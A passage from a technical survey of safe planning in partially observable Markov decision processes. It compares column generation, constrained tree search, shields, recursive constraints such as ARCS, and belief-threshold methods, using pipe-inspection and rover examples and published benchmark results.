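In the first round the limit isn't binding, so cost carries no penalty and the best policy is to run every pipe. The second mixture is the coin toss that an operator without the inspection would use, and it sets the penalty at 60 per unit of cost. At that penalty, running a pipe is worthwhile only if the chance of a crack is below 0.1, so the POMDP solver finds the policy that uses the inspection. The third round reaches the mixture we found by hand.

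The last column is useful when the calculation has to stop early. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, no policy within the limit can have a reward above λĉ plus the highest value of V − λC. The gap between this bound and the reward of the best policy found so far within the limit is the most that further calculation could still add. The bound doesn't improve in every round, as the 10.24 shows, so the planner keeps the lowest one found so far.

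Walraven and Spaan prove that the method ends with an optimal policy if the planner solves every POMDP exactly. They also let several independent agents share one limit, as when a road authority has one budget for many bridges. The linear programme then has one constraint for the budget and one for each agent, so by a standard result at most one agent has to randomize. The agents don't need to communicate once they have their policies.

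Since exact POMDP solutions are usually out of reach, Walraven and Spaan replace them with approximate ones. Their solver works out good actions at a selection of beliefs and then converts the result into a policy graph, a kind of flow chart. Each node q of the graph prescribes an action a, and the next observation o determines the next node qₒ. The expected cost from node q, if the hidden state is s, is

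C(q, s) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) Z(s′, a, o) C(qₒ, s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and observations o. Averaging over the starting belief gives the exact expected true-state cost, without any list of beliefs. This division of labour suits a safety limit well, because a poor approximation in the solver loses reward but doesn't distort the cost.

Helmeczi and colleagues nevertheless count column generation among the methods that do not guarantee a policy within the limit. Their general concern is that users stop iterative algorithms early, when the current policy may still exceed the limit. That seems too harsh on column generation, because it starts with the lowest-cost policy available and every later mixture has to satisfy the limit inside the linear programme. Stopping early should therefore reduce only the reward. In two of Walraven and Spaan's twenty bridge tests, the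 reported cost is above the limit, but by no more than 0.04 on limits of 167 and 334, which looks like numerical tolerance. The two groups also disagree about an older method, constrained point-based value iteration. Helmeczi and colleagues list it as guaranteeing a feasible policy, while Walraven and Spaan left it out of their comparison because they say it does not.

The price method depends on calculating costs correctly. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves its main guarantee for a similar algorithm by assuming that both the POMDP solver and the policy evaluation are exact, then analyses what happens when each has an error of up to ε. If the solver is slightly wrong, the agent earns a little less than it could, but if the evaluation puts a policy's cost 0.01 too low, a plan with a calculated cost of 0.05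 has a true cost of 0.06.

The 2023 paper also offers a way to interpret discounted harm. Walraven and Spaan avoid discounting because a discounted amount of a resource has no clear practical meaning. But if an operation ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, the discounted total is the expected total up to the end of the operation. A limit on the discounted total therefore makes sense for such an operation, but not for equipment that will certainly still be running next year.

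Walraven and Spaan's results on bridges are encouraging. They planned 24 steps of maintenance for up to six bridges whose condition the planner could observe only imperfectly. With six bridges and a fifth of the money that an unconstrained plan would spend, the algorithm took about 24 minutes and came within 0.15% of the upper bound. A standard robot maze called Hallway was much harder. With ten steps and an average of at most four moves, the algorithm earned 240 after 17 minutes, and its upper bound was still 102 higher. (A rival method, CALP, earned 89.)

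However, we can learn little about hidden harm from these experiments, because their costs are repair bills, robot moves and advertising fees, all of which the agent can count. The algorithm works unchanged with a cost that depends on the hidden state, but the experiments didn't include one. They do show that a limit on expected cost only loosely controls the cost of a single run. In one case with two bridges, average spending equaled the limit of 667, with a standard deviation of 119.

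### Tree search: planning one action at a time

Column generation plans for every possible history before the agent starts. An online planner considers only what might follow from the current history, chooses one action, waits for the observation and plans again. The best-known online planner for POMDPs is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010. It builds a tree of possible future histories by simulation. Each simulation starts from a hidden state drawn from the current belief and moves down the tree, mostly choosing actions that have done well so far but also some that have rarely been tried. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it chooses actions by a simple rule, such as picking at random. The planner then uses the outcome to update its estimates for every action along the way.

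Lee and colleagues added a cost limit to this procedure in 2018, and *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) extended it to problems in which states, actions and observations vary continuously. Each action in the tree now has two estimates, one for future reward and one for future cost, and the search prefers actions with a high value of reward − λ × cost. After each simulation the planner adjusts the price:

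λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − ĉ))

Here Ĉ is the estimated cost from the current history, ĉ is the limit and α is a small step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. This adjustment is called dual ascent.

In the pipe example, the Lagrange multiplier never settles. When it is below 19.5, the search selects a policy of running the pipe even after an alarm, which has an expected cost of 0.10, and each update raises the multiplier by 0.05α. When it is above 19.5, the search selects a policy of running the pipe only after a clear result, which has an expected cost of 0.02, and each update lowers the multiplier by 0.03α. These changes balance when the multiplier is below 19.5 for three-eighths of the updates, which is exactly how often the operator should run the pipe after an alarm. Averaging the selected policies over the updates therefore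 gives the right policy. A planner that used only the policy from the last update would either always run the pipe after an alarm or never do so.

Zaccaria and colleagues describe Lee and colleagues' guarantee as asymptotic and dependent on additional assumptions. It applies as the number of simulations grows without limit, but a real agent has to act after a finite number. Rare harm is the most serious problem. Suppose a pipe is cracked with probability 0.001 and the planner runs 500 simulations. There is a 61% chance that none of them starts with a cracked pipe, in which case the planner estimates the cost of running the pipe as zero. If the harm is severe enough, the missed case could account for most of the true expected cost. Some planners, such as Moss and colleagues' *ConstrainedZero*, train a neural network to estimate the risk of failure, but the network can also be wrong.

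A search that uses a single Lagrange multiplier changes its policy as it adjusts the multiplier, so the cost estimate in any branch is an average over several policies and may not describe the policy the agent ends up following. The single multiplier also controls only the average cost from the current history, not the cost within each branch below it.

Because the agent replans after every action, it must track how much of the cost limit remains. Otherwise, each new plan could use the full limit again, and the total could exceed it several times over. If the agent can't observe the cost, the most it can do is subtract the average cost under its belief, C(b, a), for each action it has taken. This is enough to enforce a limit on expected cost only as long as the belief is correct.

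### Shields: when only possibilities matter

An almost-sure constraint doesn't need prices or exact probabilities, because it depends only on the belief support B. After action a and observation o, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(s′, a, o) > 0 }

This is Bayes' rule, except that it tracks only whether each state's probability is zero. A model with n states has infinitely many beliefs but only 2ⁿ − 1 supports. With 20 states there are about a million supports, but because the number is finite, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can stay safe forever. No general algorithm exists for the corresponding question about long-run averages.

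Chatterjee and Chmelík, in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, use the term "almost-sure winning set" for the starting points from which a controller can meet its requirement with probability one. They study requirements on long-run average reward. For avoiding failures, the planner can find the winning supports by elimination:

1. Treat every support as safe.
2. Call an action permitted at a support if it fails in none of the states there and every support it can lead to is still on the safe list.
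3. Remove any support that has no permitted action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more is removed.

The repetition catches actions that do no harm themselves but leave the agent without a safe way to continue. Suppose the operator has to open a valve before running the pipe, and once the valve is open the water can go nowhere else. The first round removes the support "cracked or sound, valve open", because the only remaining action might run a cracked pipe. The second round rules out opening the valve while the pipe may be cracked, although opening it causes no leak. The operator may still take the detour or, with a perfect inspection, inspect and then open the valve if the pipe is sound. With the 80% inspection, neither result removes a state from the support, so the valve stays shut.

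A shield applies the result while the agent is running. It updates the support after every observation and blocks any action that isn't permitted for that support. Any planner or learning algorithm can choose among the remaining actions. The shield doesn't determine which safe action earns the most reward, and finding that action still requires solving a POMDP.

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, built a shield for agents that can run out of a resource such as battery charge. The agent must reach a goal with probability one and never exhaust the resource, which it can refill only at certain places. For each support and action, the shield stores the lowest charge at which that action is safe. This keeps the model much smaller than it would be if every battery level were a separate state. The shield is exact in that it blocks every action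 that could lead to exhaustion or make the goal unreachable, and blocks no policy that meets both requirements.

To calculate those numbers, the method uses a simplified model that pairs each support with a guess at the true state and treats the guess as visible. An agent that could see the guess might succeed where a real agent can't. In one of the paper's examples, the agent cannot tell two states apart, and the action that is right in one can leave it stuck in the other. The algorithm therefore finds refilling places from which the goal is out of reach, stops counting them as refilling places, and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of states.

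Ajdarów and colleagues compared POMCP combined with the shield to POMCP alone. With POMCP alone, an agent that ran out of energy was treated as broken down and could never reach the goal. They averaged each test over 100 runs, or 1,000 for the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger before choosing a door. In this version, listening uses energy.

| Test | States | Never ran out, with shield | Never ran out, without | Reached goal, with shield | Reached goal, without |
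|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, unreliable hearing | 8 | 100% | 86.8% | 57.3% | 48.5% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 64 | 100% | 61% | 98% | 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 400 | 100% | 6% | 87% | 5% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 22,434 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 56% |

The result is clearest for the underwater vehicle. Currents push it off course and its position sensor is noisy, so an agent that doesn't reserve enough charge is very likely to run out. In Manhattan, survival differs by only one run in a hundred, which is not statistically significant. Even a hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%, so the evidence that the shield never fails is the proof, not the experiment. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the shielded agent's lower success rate in Manhattan to a quick route that the shield rules out because it carries a small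 risk of exhaustion. The comparison doesn't show how a shield performs against a planner with a cost limit, because ordinary POMCP has none.

The calculation was faster than the worst case suggests. Computing the shield took about eight minutes for the largest underwater grid but only 65 seconds for Manhattan, which has 56 times as many states. Manhattan was probably faster because the car's observations leave little uncertainty. The model has three states for every observation, matching the three levels of traffic that the car can't see, so few supports arise. Computation time depends more on how much the agent can confuse states with one another than on how many states there are.

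The battery is also easier to protect than the pipe. Ajdarów and colleagues assume that the agent can always read its charge level, with a safety margin if the sensor is imprecise. The hidden state affects how much charge a journey uses, but the agent learns the amount immediately afterwards. A shield that limits a pipe to three leaks would have no reading of the leak count if the leaks go unnoticed. It would have to be based on the worst history consistent with the observations, and would soon block most runs.

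Zaccaria and colleagues describe the theory for known models mainly through the results above: near-optimal policies for a fixed horizon, error bounds for price methods after a finite number of rounds, and asymptotic convergence for tree search. The table shows what a planner can guarantee under each kind of limit.

| Limit | What a planner can guarantee | Computation | What must be right in the model |
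|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, finite horizon, column generation | The best policy if it solves each POMDP exactly; otherwise a policy within the limit and a bound on the lost reward | PSPACE-complete subproblems if exact; the approximate version can stop at any time | Every probability, and the cost of every state and action |
| Expected cost, tree search | Convergence to the limit as simulations increase without end, under additional assumptions | As much time per action as the designer allows | A simulator with the right probabilities, including those of rare events |
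| Chance constraint, fixed horizon | A near-optimal deterministic policy | Polynomial in the size of the model, but with an exponent that grows with the horizon | Every probability |
| Long-run average, no end date | Nothing in general | Undecidable, and no general approximation exists | No accuracy in the model is enough |
| Almost-sure constraint | No failure at any time, if a safe policy exists | Exponential in the number of states at worst | Only which transitions and observations are possible, and which actions fail |

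## Why would an optimal agent take an action it knows to be unsafe?

An expected-cost constraint applies only at the starting belief, so an agent that follows the best policy within the limit may later learn that it is in a bad position and go ahead anyway. Ho and colleagues show this with a rover that has to cross a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A gives a higher reward, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected total cost must be at most 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a reading of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time.

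Suppose the sensor reading indicates rocks. The probability that tunnel A is rocky is now 0.8, so entering it has an expected cost of 8, while tunnel B has a cost of 0. The optimal policy still sends the rover into tunnel A. Half of all readings indicate rocks and lead to an expected cost of 8, and the other half are clear and lead to an expected cost of 2, so the expected cost before the reading is 5, which is exactly the limit. Since tunnel A gives more reward, the rover enters it after either reading, and the sensor has no effect on its choice.

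Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. The pipe operator did this earlier by running the pipe after some alarms, at an expected cost of 0.31.

The rarer an observation of danger is, the more harm an averaged limit permits after it. If the observation has probability p and the agent causes no harm otherwise, the expected cost after that observation can be as high as ĉ / p, where ĉ is the limit. With a limit of 0.05 and an observation that occurs once in a thousand runs, the expected cost can reach 50. Testing may not reveal the problem, because 300 runs would miss such an observation with probability 0.74. For this reason, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) accepts an averaged cost limit as a safety requirement only when the limit is zero.

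### Why the agent changes its mind when it replans

Most planning methods break a problem into parts. They find the best decision at each later point, then use those answers to choose the earlier decisions. This requires optimal substructure, meaning that each part can be solved on its own and that the best overall plan combines the best plans for its parts.

The cave problem lacks this property. Let x be the expected cost after a reading of rocks and y the expected cost after a clear reading. The limit requires (x + y) / 2 ≤ 5. Entering tunnel A after a reading of rocks makes x equal to 8, so y can be at most 2. The right action after a reading of rocks therefore depends on what the rover would have done after a clear reading.

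A planner that replans after the reading ignores the other case. The expected cost of 8 exceeds the limit of 5, so it chooses tunnel B. Under the original plan, the pipe operator runs the pipe after 37.5% of alarms. An operator who replans after an alarm, with the limit still at 0.05, can run it after only 0.05 / 0.31, or about 16%, of alarms. This lowers the average earnings from 9.025 to 8.69 and the average cost from 0.05 to 0.033.

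Replanning therefore makes the operator more careful, but it can also lose the benefit of an earlier decision. Ho and colleagues built a simplified cave in which the rover can bypass the tunnels at the start, for a guaranteed cost of 5 and a reward of 10. It can also approach them, take a reading and enter tunnel A regardless of the result, for an expected cost of 5 and a reward of 12. The best policy under the limit on average cost is to approach. But a rover that approaches and then replans after a reading of rocks gives up the large reward, and in their experiments it earned only 6.12 on average, less than the 10 it would have earned by taking the bypass.

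Ho and colleagues trace the problem to a 1996 paper by Haviv on constrained MDPs, where the agent sees the state. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, complained that most work on constrained control paid little attention to whether risk preferences stay consistent over time.

A planner can also remove the inconsistency while keeping the average limit. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, treat the level of the limit as part of the state. When new information arrives, the planner may raise the level in one branch and lower it in another, as long as the average stays the same. Their proof covers problems with a visible state and a limit on the final state, but the idea is easy to apply to the pipe. The operator starts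 with 0.05, assigns 0.027 to a clear result and 0.115 to an alarm, and records both numbers. Replanning after an alarm with a limit of 0.115 then gives 37.5%, as in the original plan.

An agent under an average limit contradicts itself only if someone resets the limit to 0.05 after the alarm. Consistency doesn't make the behaviour any safer, though. A consistent rover has a limit of 8 for the tunnel that looks rocky, and still enters it.

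### Why banning coin tosses does not help

The operator may run the pipe after an alarm even if the plan involves no coin toss. If the limit is 0.1, always running the pipe meets the limit exactly, so the operator runs it after every alarm. Banning randomness does prevent this when the limit is 0.05, because the best deterministic policy is then to run the pipe only after a clear result, but that is a coincidence of the numbers.

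The rover's policy of always entering tunnel A is also deterministic. Ho and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the designer states the problem, and that changing the algorithm or allowing only deterministic policies will not fix it.

### A limit that applies after every history

Their remedy is the recursive constraint, which has to hold at every history the policy can reach. Let V(bₜ) be the expected discounted cost from the current belief onwards under the policy, and let W(hₜ) be the expected cost of the actions taken so far:

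W(hₜ) = C(b₀, a₀) + γ C(b₁, a₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹ C(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The policy must satisfy

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

for every reachable history hₜ. At the start, W is zero and this is the ordinary expected-cost constraint. At later histories it no longer includes branches that didn't happen, so a clear reading can't make up for a bad one.

For planning, it is easier to keep a running bound d(h) on the cost that the agent may still incur:

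d(h₀) = ĉ  and  d(hₜ₊₁) = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

After each action, the agent subtracts the expected cost of that action. Dividing by γ restates the remainder in the next step's terms, since the original limit discounts later costs. The constraint is then simply V(bₜ) ≤ d(hₜ). In the cave, taking the reading costs nothing, so the bound stays at 5. Entering tunnel A is permitted after a clear reading, when it costs 2, and forbidden after a reading of rocks, when it costs 8. (Before any reading it costs exactly 5 and is permitted, so an agent may prefer not to look.)

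With a limit of 0.05 and no discounting, an operator whose inspection comes back clear may run the pipe once, at an expected cost of 0.027. The remaining 0.023 isn't enough for a second run at the same belief. If another independent inspection is also clear, the expected cost per run falls to 0.0069, and the operator may run the pipe three more times.

Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies the recursive constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose the best policy tosses a coin after an alarm. If the coin lands on "run", the operator reaches a new history where the bound has already fallen by the full 0.31. A limit of 0.05 is too small for that, however unlikely the coin was to land on "run". Every action the policy might take must therefore be permissible by itself, so the operator can always take the most rewarding one instead of tossing a coin.

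They also prove that optimal substructure returns when the planner treats the belief and the running bound together as the state. Two histories with the same belief and bound then lead to the same planning problem, which the planner can solve without considering other branches.

The running bound can underestimate hidden harm because it fixes each action's expected cost using the agent's belief at the time. Suppose the operator runs the pipe after a clear result, then inspects it again and gets an alarm. The chance that the pipe is cracked is back to 0.1, so the chance that the earlier run leaked is also 0.1, twice the whole limit. The running bound still records a cost of 0.027, leaving 0.023 of the limit. The recursive constraint limits the harm the agent predicts before each action, but it doesn't account for later evidence about past harm.

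### How ARCS searches for a policy

The algorithm that Ho and colleagues propose, ARCS, builds a tree of possible histories. Before it starts, it calculates a fallback policy that keeps cost as low as it can and ignores reward. The agent switches to this fallback wherever the tree ends. Each node of the tree stores the belief, the running bound, and upper and lower estimates of future reward and cost. It also stores the number of further steps for which ARCS can guarantee that the constraint will hold. ARCS then repeats three operations:

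1. Extend the tree, half the time towards the histories where the reward estimates are high and uncertain, and half the time at random.
2. Work back from the new nodes towards the root. At each node, choose the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose cost is certain to stay within the bound.
3. Delete nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the bound, and actions that can't match the reward of another action already known to be safe at every later step.

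The algorithm stops when it can guarantee the constraint for all future steps and the upper and lower estimates of reward at the root are within a chosen error ε of each other. Ho and colleagues prove that any policy it returns on stopping satisfies the recursive constraint and earns a reward within ε of the maximum possible.

ARCS may never stop, however, because its test for a permanent guarantee is strict. It accepts the fallback policy at the end of a branch if that policy has zero cost from there on, or if incurring its worst single-step cost at every future step would still keep the total within the bound. Suppose the fallback's cost is at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.95. The worst discounted total is 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2. If the remaining bound is 0.1, ARCS can guarantee only 13 more steps, even if the fallback's actual total would be much less than 0.1. It then has to search deeper,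 where the test may fail again. This doesn't happen in the pipe example because the detour has zero cost. If a designer stops ARCS early, it returns the best policy found so far and the number of steps for which the guarantee holds.

### What the experiments measured

Ho and colleagues tested ARCS on the simplified cave, which they call the counter-example, and on a larger version called Tunnels. The three tunnels in Tunnels have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 at the end, and their probabilities of rocks are 0.8, 0.4 and zero, respectively. They also used a version of the Tiger problem in which listening has a cost, and several sizes of RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting. They compared ARCS mainly with column generation, including a version that replanned before every action with an updated belief and running bound. Each method had five minutes to plan.

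The violation rate is the share of runs in which the running bound d(h) falls below zero. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the violation rate.

| Benchmark | Limit | Column generation | Column generation with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-example | 5 | 12.00; 0.51 | 6.12; 0.00 | 10.00; 0 |
| Tiger | 3 | −1.69; 0.75 | −2.98; 0.14 | −5.75; 0 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 1 | 10.43; 0.51 | 1.68; 0.78 | 6.52; 0 |
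| RockSample, 7 rocks | 1 | 11.98; 0.41 | 9.64; 0.18 | 11.77; 0 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 1 | 10.78; 0.36 | 11.17; 0.20 | 6.61; 0 |
| Tunnels | 1 | 1.61; 0.50 | 1.22; 0.31 | 1.03; 0 |

The violation rates measure compliance with the recursive bound, which ARCS was designed to satisfy and column generation was not. Column generation's average cost was within the limit it was given on all six benchmarks, allowing for sampling error, so a violation rate of 0.51 is compatible with meeting that limit. The behaviour appeared in at least a third of runs on every benchmark, which shows that it isn't confined to the invented cave example.

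The violation rate also doesn't measure actual damage. A rover that enters tunnel A after a clear reading hits rocks one time in five, at a cost of 10. Hitting them doesn't count as a violation because the expected cost was only 2.

Avoiding violations reduced the reward by 17% in the counter-example and 36% in Tunnels. These are probably fair estimates of the stricter limit's effect, because ARCS matched the other planners on both problems when Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, which was too high to have any effect. But on RockSample with 7 rocks and the same limit of 1,000, ARCS earned 14.9 while SARSOP, a planner for ordinary POMDPs, earned 23.9. Weak search may therefore explain some of the reward ARCS lost on the harder problems.

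In Tunnels, column generation sent the rover into the first tunnel in 51% of runs, even when the rover had observed rocks there. Raising observation accuracy from 80% to 95% barely changed column generation's violation rate. ARCS never used that tunnel and chose between the other two based on the rover's observations. Its average cost was 0.44, less than half the limit.

Helmeczi and colleagues disagree with Walraven and Spaan, who hold that constrained point-based value iteration doesn't guarantee compliance with the cost limit. Ho and colleagues' version of the method averaged a cost of 1.62 in Tunnels, where the limit was 1, which supports Walraven and Spaan's view. However, Ho and colleagues had to fill in details missing from the original description, so the failure could belong to their version. On the two larger RockSample problems in the table, the method had no violations because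 it earned nothing and incurred no cost.

### Later work on limits at every history

Planning a whole tree in advance is slow. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) looked for a faster way to respect the limit within each branch. They modified the online tree search described earlier to give every history its own Lagrange multiplier and pass the remaining allowance down the tree, using the same formula as d(h). The planner can then accept a risky first step and still act cautiously after bad news.

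In their version of Tiger, the share of runs that ended over the limit fell from 59% to 27%, but the average reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. In LightDark, where an agent must locate itself before heading for a goal, the share fell from 10% to 2% with no clear loss of reward. Results did not improve in a problem about storing carbon dioxide underground, where the limit was zero and eight or nine runs in ten exceeded it with either method. Stocco and colleagues suggest using the method to plan under recursive constraints, but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee safety if the search stops early.

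*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a different limit for agents that can see the state. After every reachable history, the expected discounted cost from then on must be at most θ(s), a threshold that depends on the current state s. Past costs don't reduce this threshold. A designer could set a lower threshold for states where a robot has just entered a crowd.

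We can compare this limit with the others on one pipe job that uses the 80% inspection if we treat the belief as the visible state and set every threshold to 0.05.

| Limit of 0.05 applies to | Alarms after which the operator runs the pipe | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost from the start | 37.5% | 0.05 | 9.025 |
| Expected future cost after every history | 16% | 0.033 | 8.69 |
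| Past and future expected cost after every history | None | 0.02 | 8.44 |

The middle row still allows a coin toss after an alarm. The threshold applies before the toss, and once the operator has run the pipe, no future cost remains to limit. Ho and colleagues' result about deterministic policies therefore depends on counting the cost of the action the agent actually took.

Under Gan and Mandal's limit, an agent may need memory even when it observes the full state. In one example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a third, where it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in one starting state and 1 everywhere else. If the agent considers only its current state, it can never take the action, because it might have started where the threshold is 0. Remembering where it started lets it take the action half the time.

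Under recursive constraints, finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. If the policy can use memory, an algorithm can find a near-optimal one in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, although the policy may exceed each threshold by a small amount. The algorithm is fast only when the number of states is manageable. In a POMDP the states would be beliefs, which are usually far too numerous, so the algorithm doesn't make recursive constraints easy to handle when the state is hidden.

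### When an average is the right limit

One defense of column generation is that it did what the designer asked, keeping the average cost within the limit and earning more than ARCS on all six benchmarks. In the counter-example, ARCS chose the bypass, which causes 5 units of damage every time, while always entering tunnel A causes 10 about half the time and none otherwise. Over a thousand trips the total damage is about the same, so the recursive constraint didn't reduce it, and column generation earns about 2,000 more.

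For many costs this defence is convincing. If a company runs a thousand rovers and pays for repairs from one budget, cheap trips really do pay for expensive ones. The same is true of fuel bought for a fleet and of most delays. In Ho and colleagues' version of Tiger, the only cost is listening, so the violation rate of 0.75 means only that the agent often spent longer listening than the limit would allow in a single run. Requiring every run to stay within the average would lose reward for no obvious benefit. (Fuel in a single tank is different, because a vehicle that runs dry can't use what another one saved.)

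The defence fails when the people who bear the harm gain nothing from the savings elsewhere. Clear results on other days don't protect someone standing next to a pipe after an alarm. The defence also fails if the loss ends the operation. If a mission loses its only rover, there are no later trips to even out the average.

Public authorities often accept a small risk to each of many people, which may seem a reason to average injuries, but they usually do so before anyone knows who will be hurt. After a sensor reading that indicates rocks, or after an alarm, the agent has evidence that this particular occasion is dangerous, and a limit on average injuries lets it proceed because other occasions were safer. A designer who would not accept that explanation from a human operator should apply the limit after every history and expect to lose some reward.

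## If the agent's belief says an action is safe, how often is it safe in fact?

A limit that applies after every history is only as good as the agent's estimate of harm at that history. The simplest limit of this kind is a belief threshold, which permits an action only if the current belief gives immediate harm a probability of at most δ:

r(b, a) ≤ δ

As before, r(b, a) is the total belief in states where action a fails. With δ = 0.05, the pipe operator may run the pipe after a clear result, when the chance of a crack is 0.027, but must take the detour after an alarm, when the chance is 0.31. For a single job, the recursive constraint produced the same policy, with an average reward of 8.44 and harm in 2% of jobs. The agent needs only its current belief to apply the rule, not a record of past costs.

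### When the belief is exactly right

If the model is correct and the agent applies Bayes' rule without approximation, its belief is the true probability of each state given the history h. It follows that

P(harm | h, a) = r(b, a)

and, averaging over histories, that the frequency of harm equals the average probability the belief gave it. In 1,000 pipe jobs, the operator runs the 740 or so pipes with clear results and causes about 20 leaks, which is the 2.7% that the belief predicted.

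The identity holds however the agent chooses its actions, as long as the choice depends only on the history and perhaps a coin toss. Under a threshold δ, the share of permitted actions that cause immediate harm is therefore at most δ on average.

The 2.7% is an average over jobs that look the same to the agent. Of the 100 cracked pipes among those 1,000, the operator runs 20, so anyone living next to a cracked pipe faces a 20% risk. Someone with more information can also pick out groups of jobs where the agent underestimates the risk. If old pipes crack more often and the operator's records don't include age, a supervisor who knows the ages will find that old pipes leak more than 2.7% of the time after a clear result, and new ones less.

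### A small risk at every step

A belief threshold applies separately to each step, so the total risk can keep growing as the agent acts. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator who runs a different pipe each day, always after a clear result, meets the 0.05 threshold every time but still has a 94% chance of causing at least one leak in 100 runs.

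Harm over many steps can be more likely than it would be if the steps were independent. If exactly one of 100 pipes is cracked and leaks go unnoticed, the operator can run every pipe at a belief of 0.01 and be certain to cause harm. With exact beliefs, the chance of any harm in N steps is at most Nδ, the sum of the limits on risk at each step. To keep the chance of harm in 100 steps to at most 5%, a designer can therefore set δ to 0.0005. Assuming independence would raise this only to 0.00051, so the assumption is hardly worth making.

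### How far a wrong belief can mislead

No real agent has an exact belief. A common measure of the error is the total variation distance between the agent's belief b and the exact posterior b*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states A:

e = max over A of |b(A) − b*(A)|

The states in which an action fails form one such set, so the agent's estimate of the probability of harm is off by at most e. An action that passes the threshold therefore has a true risk of at most δ + e. A designer who knows e can compensate by lowering the threshold to δ − e, but only if e is no larger than δ. This is a serious restriction for rare harms, because a belief that is very accurate by most standards can still be off by more than one in a thousand.

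One source of error is a wrong model. Suppose the operator believes that the inspection catches 80% of cracks, but it actually catches 50%. As before, it correctly clears 80% of sound pipes. After a clear result, the operator believes the chance of a crack is 0.027, but the true chance is 0.05 / 0.77, or about 0.065, which is above the threshold of 0.05.

Repeated observations can increase the error caused by a wrong model. If the operator inspects the same pipe five times and treats the errors as independent, five clear results reduce the belief in a crack to about 0.0001. If the inspection has a blind spot and repeats the same mistake every time, the true probability stays at 0.027, about 250 times higher. The total variation distance between the two beliefs is still less than 0.03, so a small absolute error can matter a great deal when the threshold is strict.

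Approximation adds further errors. Many planners use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a sample of possible states, or particles. The filter moves each particle according to the model, weights it by how probable the latest observation is in that state, and draws a new sample using those weights. If the filter draws 100 particles after a clear result, there is a 6% chance that none of them represents a cracked pipe. The belief in a crack is then zero, and later alarms can't raise it, because the pipe doesn't change and reweighting only affects particles still in the sample.

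Agents that keep only recent observations make a different mistake. In one job the operator inspects a pipe, gets an alarm, and then waits until the alarm drops out of memory. The estimate returns from 0.31 to 0.1, though the pipe has not changed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, assume that this kind of error shrinks exponentially as the memory gets longer, so that a memory of W steps gives a belief within Cγᵂ of the exact one in total variation, where C is a constant and γ is less than one. The assumption is plausible for blood glucose, their main application, because the effects of a meal wear off. It fails for a pipe that the operator inspects only once, because an old alarm is as informative as a new one.

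Optimisation makes all of these errors more dangerous. Suppose an agent can choose from 20 routes, each with a true risk of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.05. The errors in its risk estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Any one route has only a 16% chance of appearing to pass, but there is a 97% chance that at least one does, and the agent will take one that does. Estimates that are accurate on average across actions can therefore be too low for the actions the agent selects. If the riskier routes have higher rewards, as they often do, the agent has even more reason to choose one whose risk it has underestimated. An agent with exact beliefs avoids this problem because it doesn't underestimate any route's risk.

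### Learning risk from simulated failures

Moss and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the risk that remains after each possible action, which would otherwise take many simulations to calculate. To train the network, they run complete episodes in a simulator and label each belief 1 if the true state and action count as a failure at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. The training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the network's output equals the frequency of failure among beliefs that give it the same input. Training therefore pushes the network directly toward the identity above, using labels from the true state.

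However, the network receives only the mean and standard deviation of the belief. A belief that the robot is on one side of a pit or the other can have the same mean and standard deviation as a belief that it is probably in the middle of the pit, so the network has to assign both the same risk.

During the search, the planner compares each estimate F(b, a) with a threshold Δ(b) that starts at the designer's target Δ₀ and changes as the search proceeds:

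- if F(b, a) is above Δ(b), the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀)
- otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀

Here η is a step size. The planner keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions it has tried, and permits an action if its estimate is at most the larger of Δ₀ and Δ(b). The rule can therefore relax the target but never tighten it. It is meant to ensure that at least one action is always available.

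The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that Moss and colleagues cite for its convergence guarantee. That guarantee doesn't obviously extend to safety. With a target of 0.01, each upward step is 99 times as large as a downward one, so the threshold settles where about 1% of the network's estimates exceed it. This would happen even if every estimate were too low.

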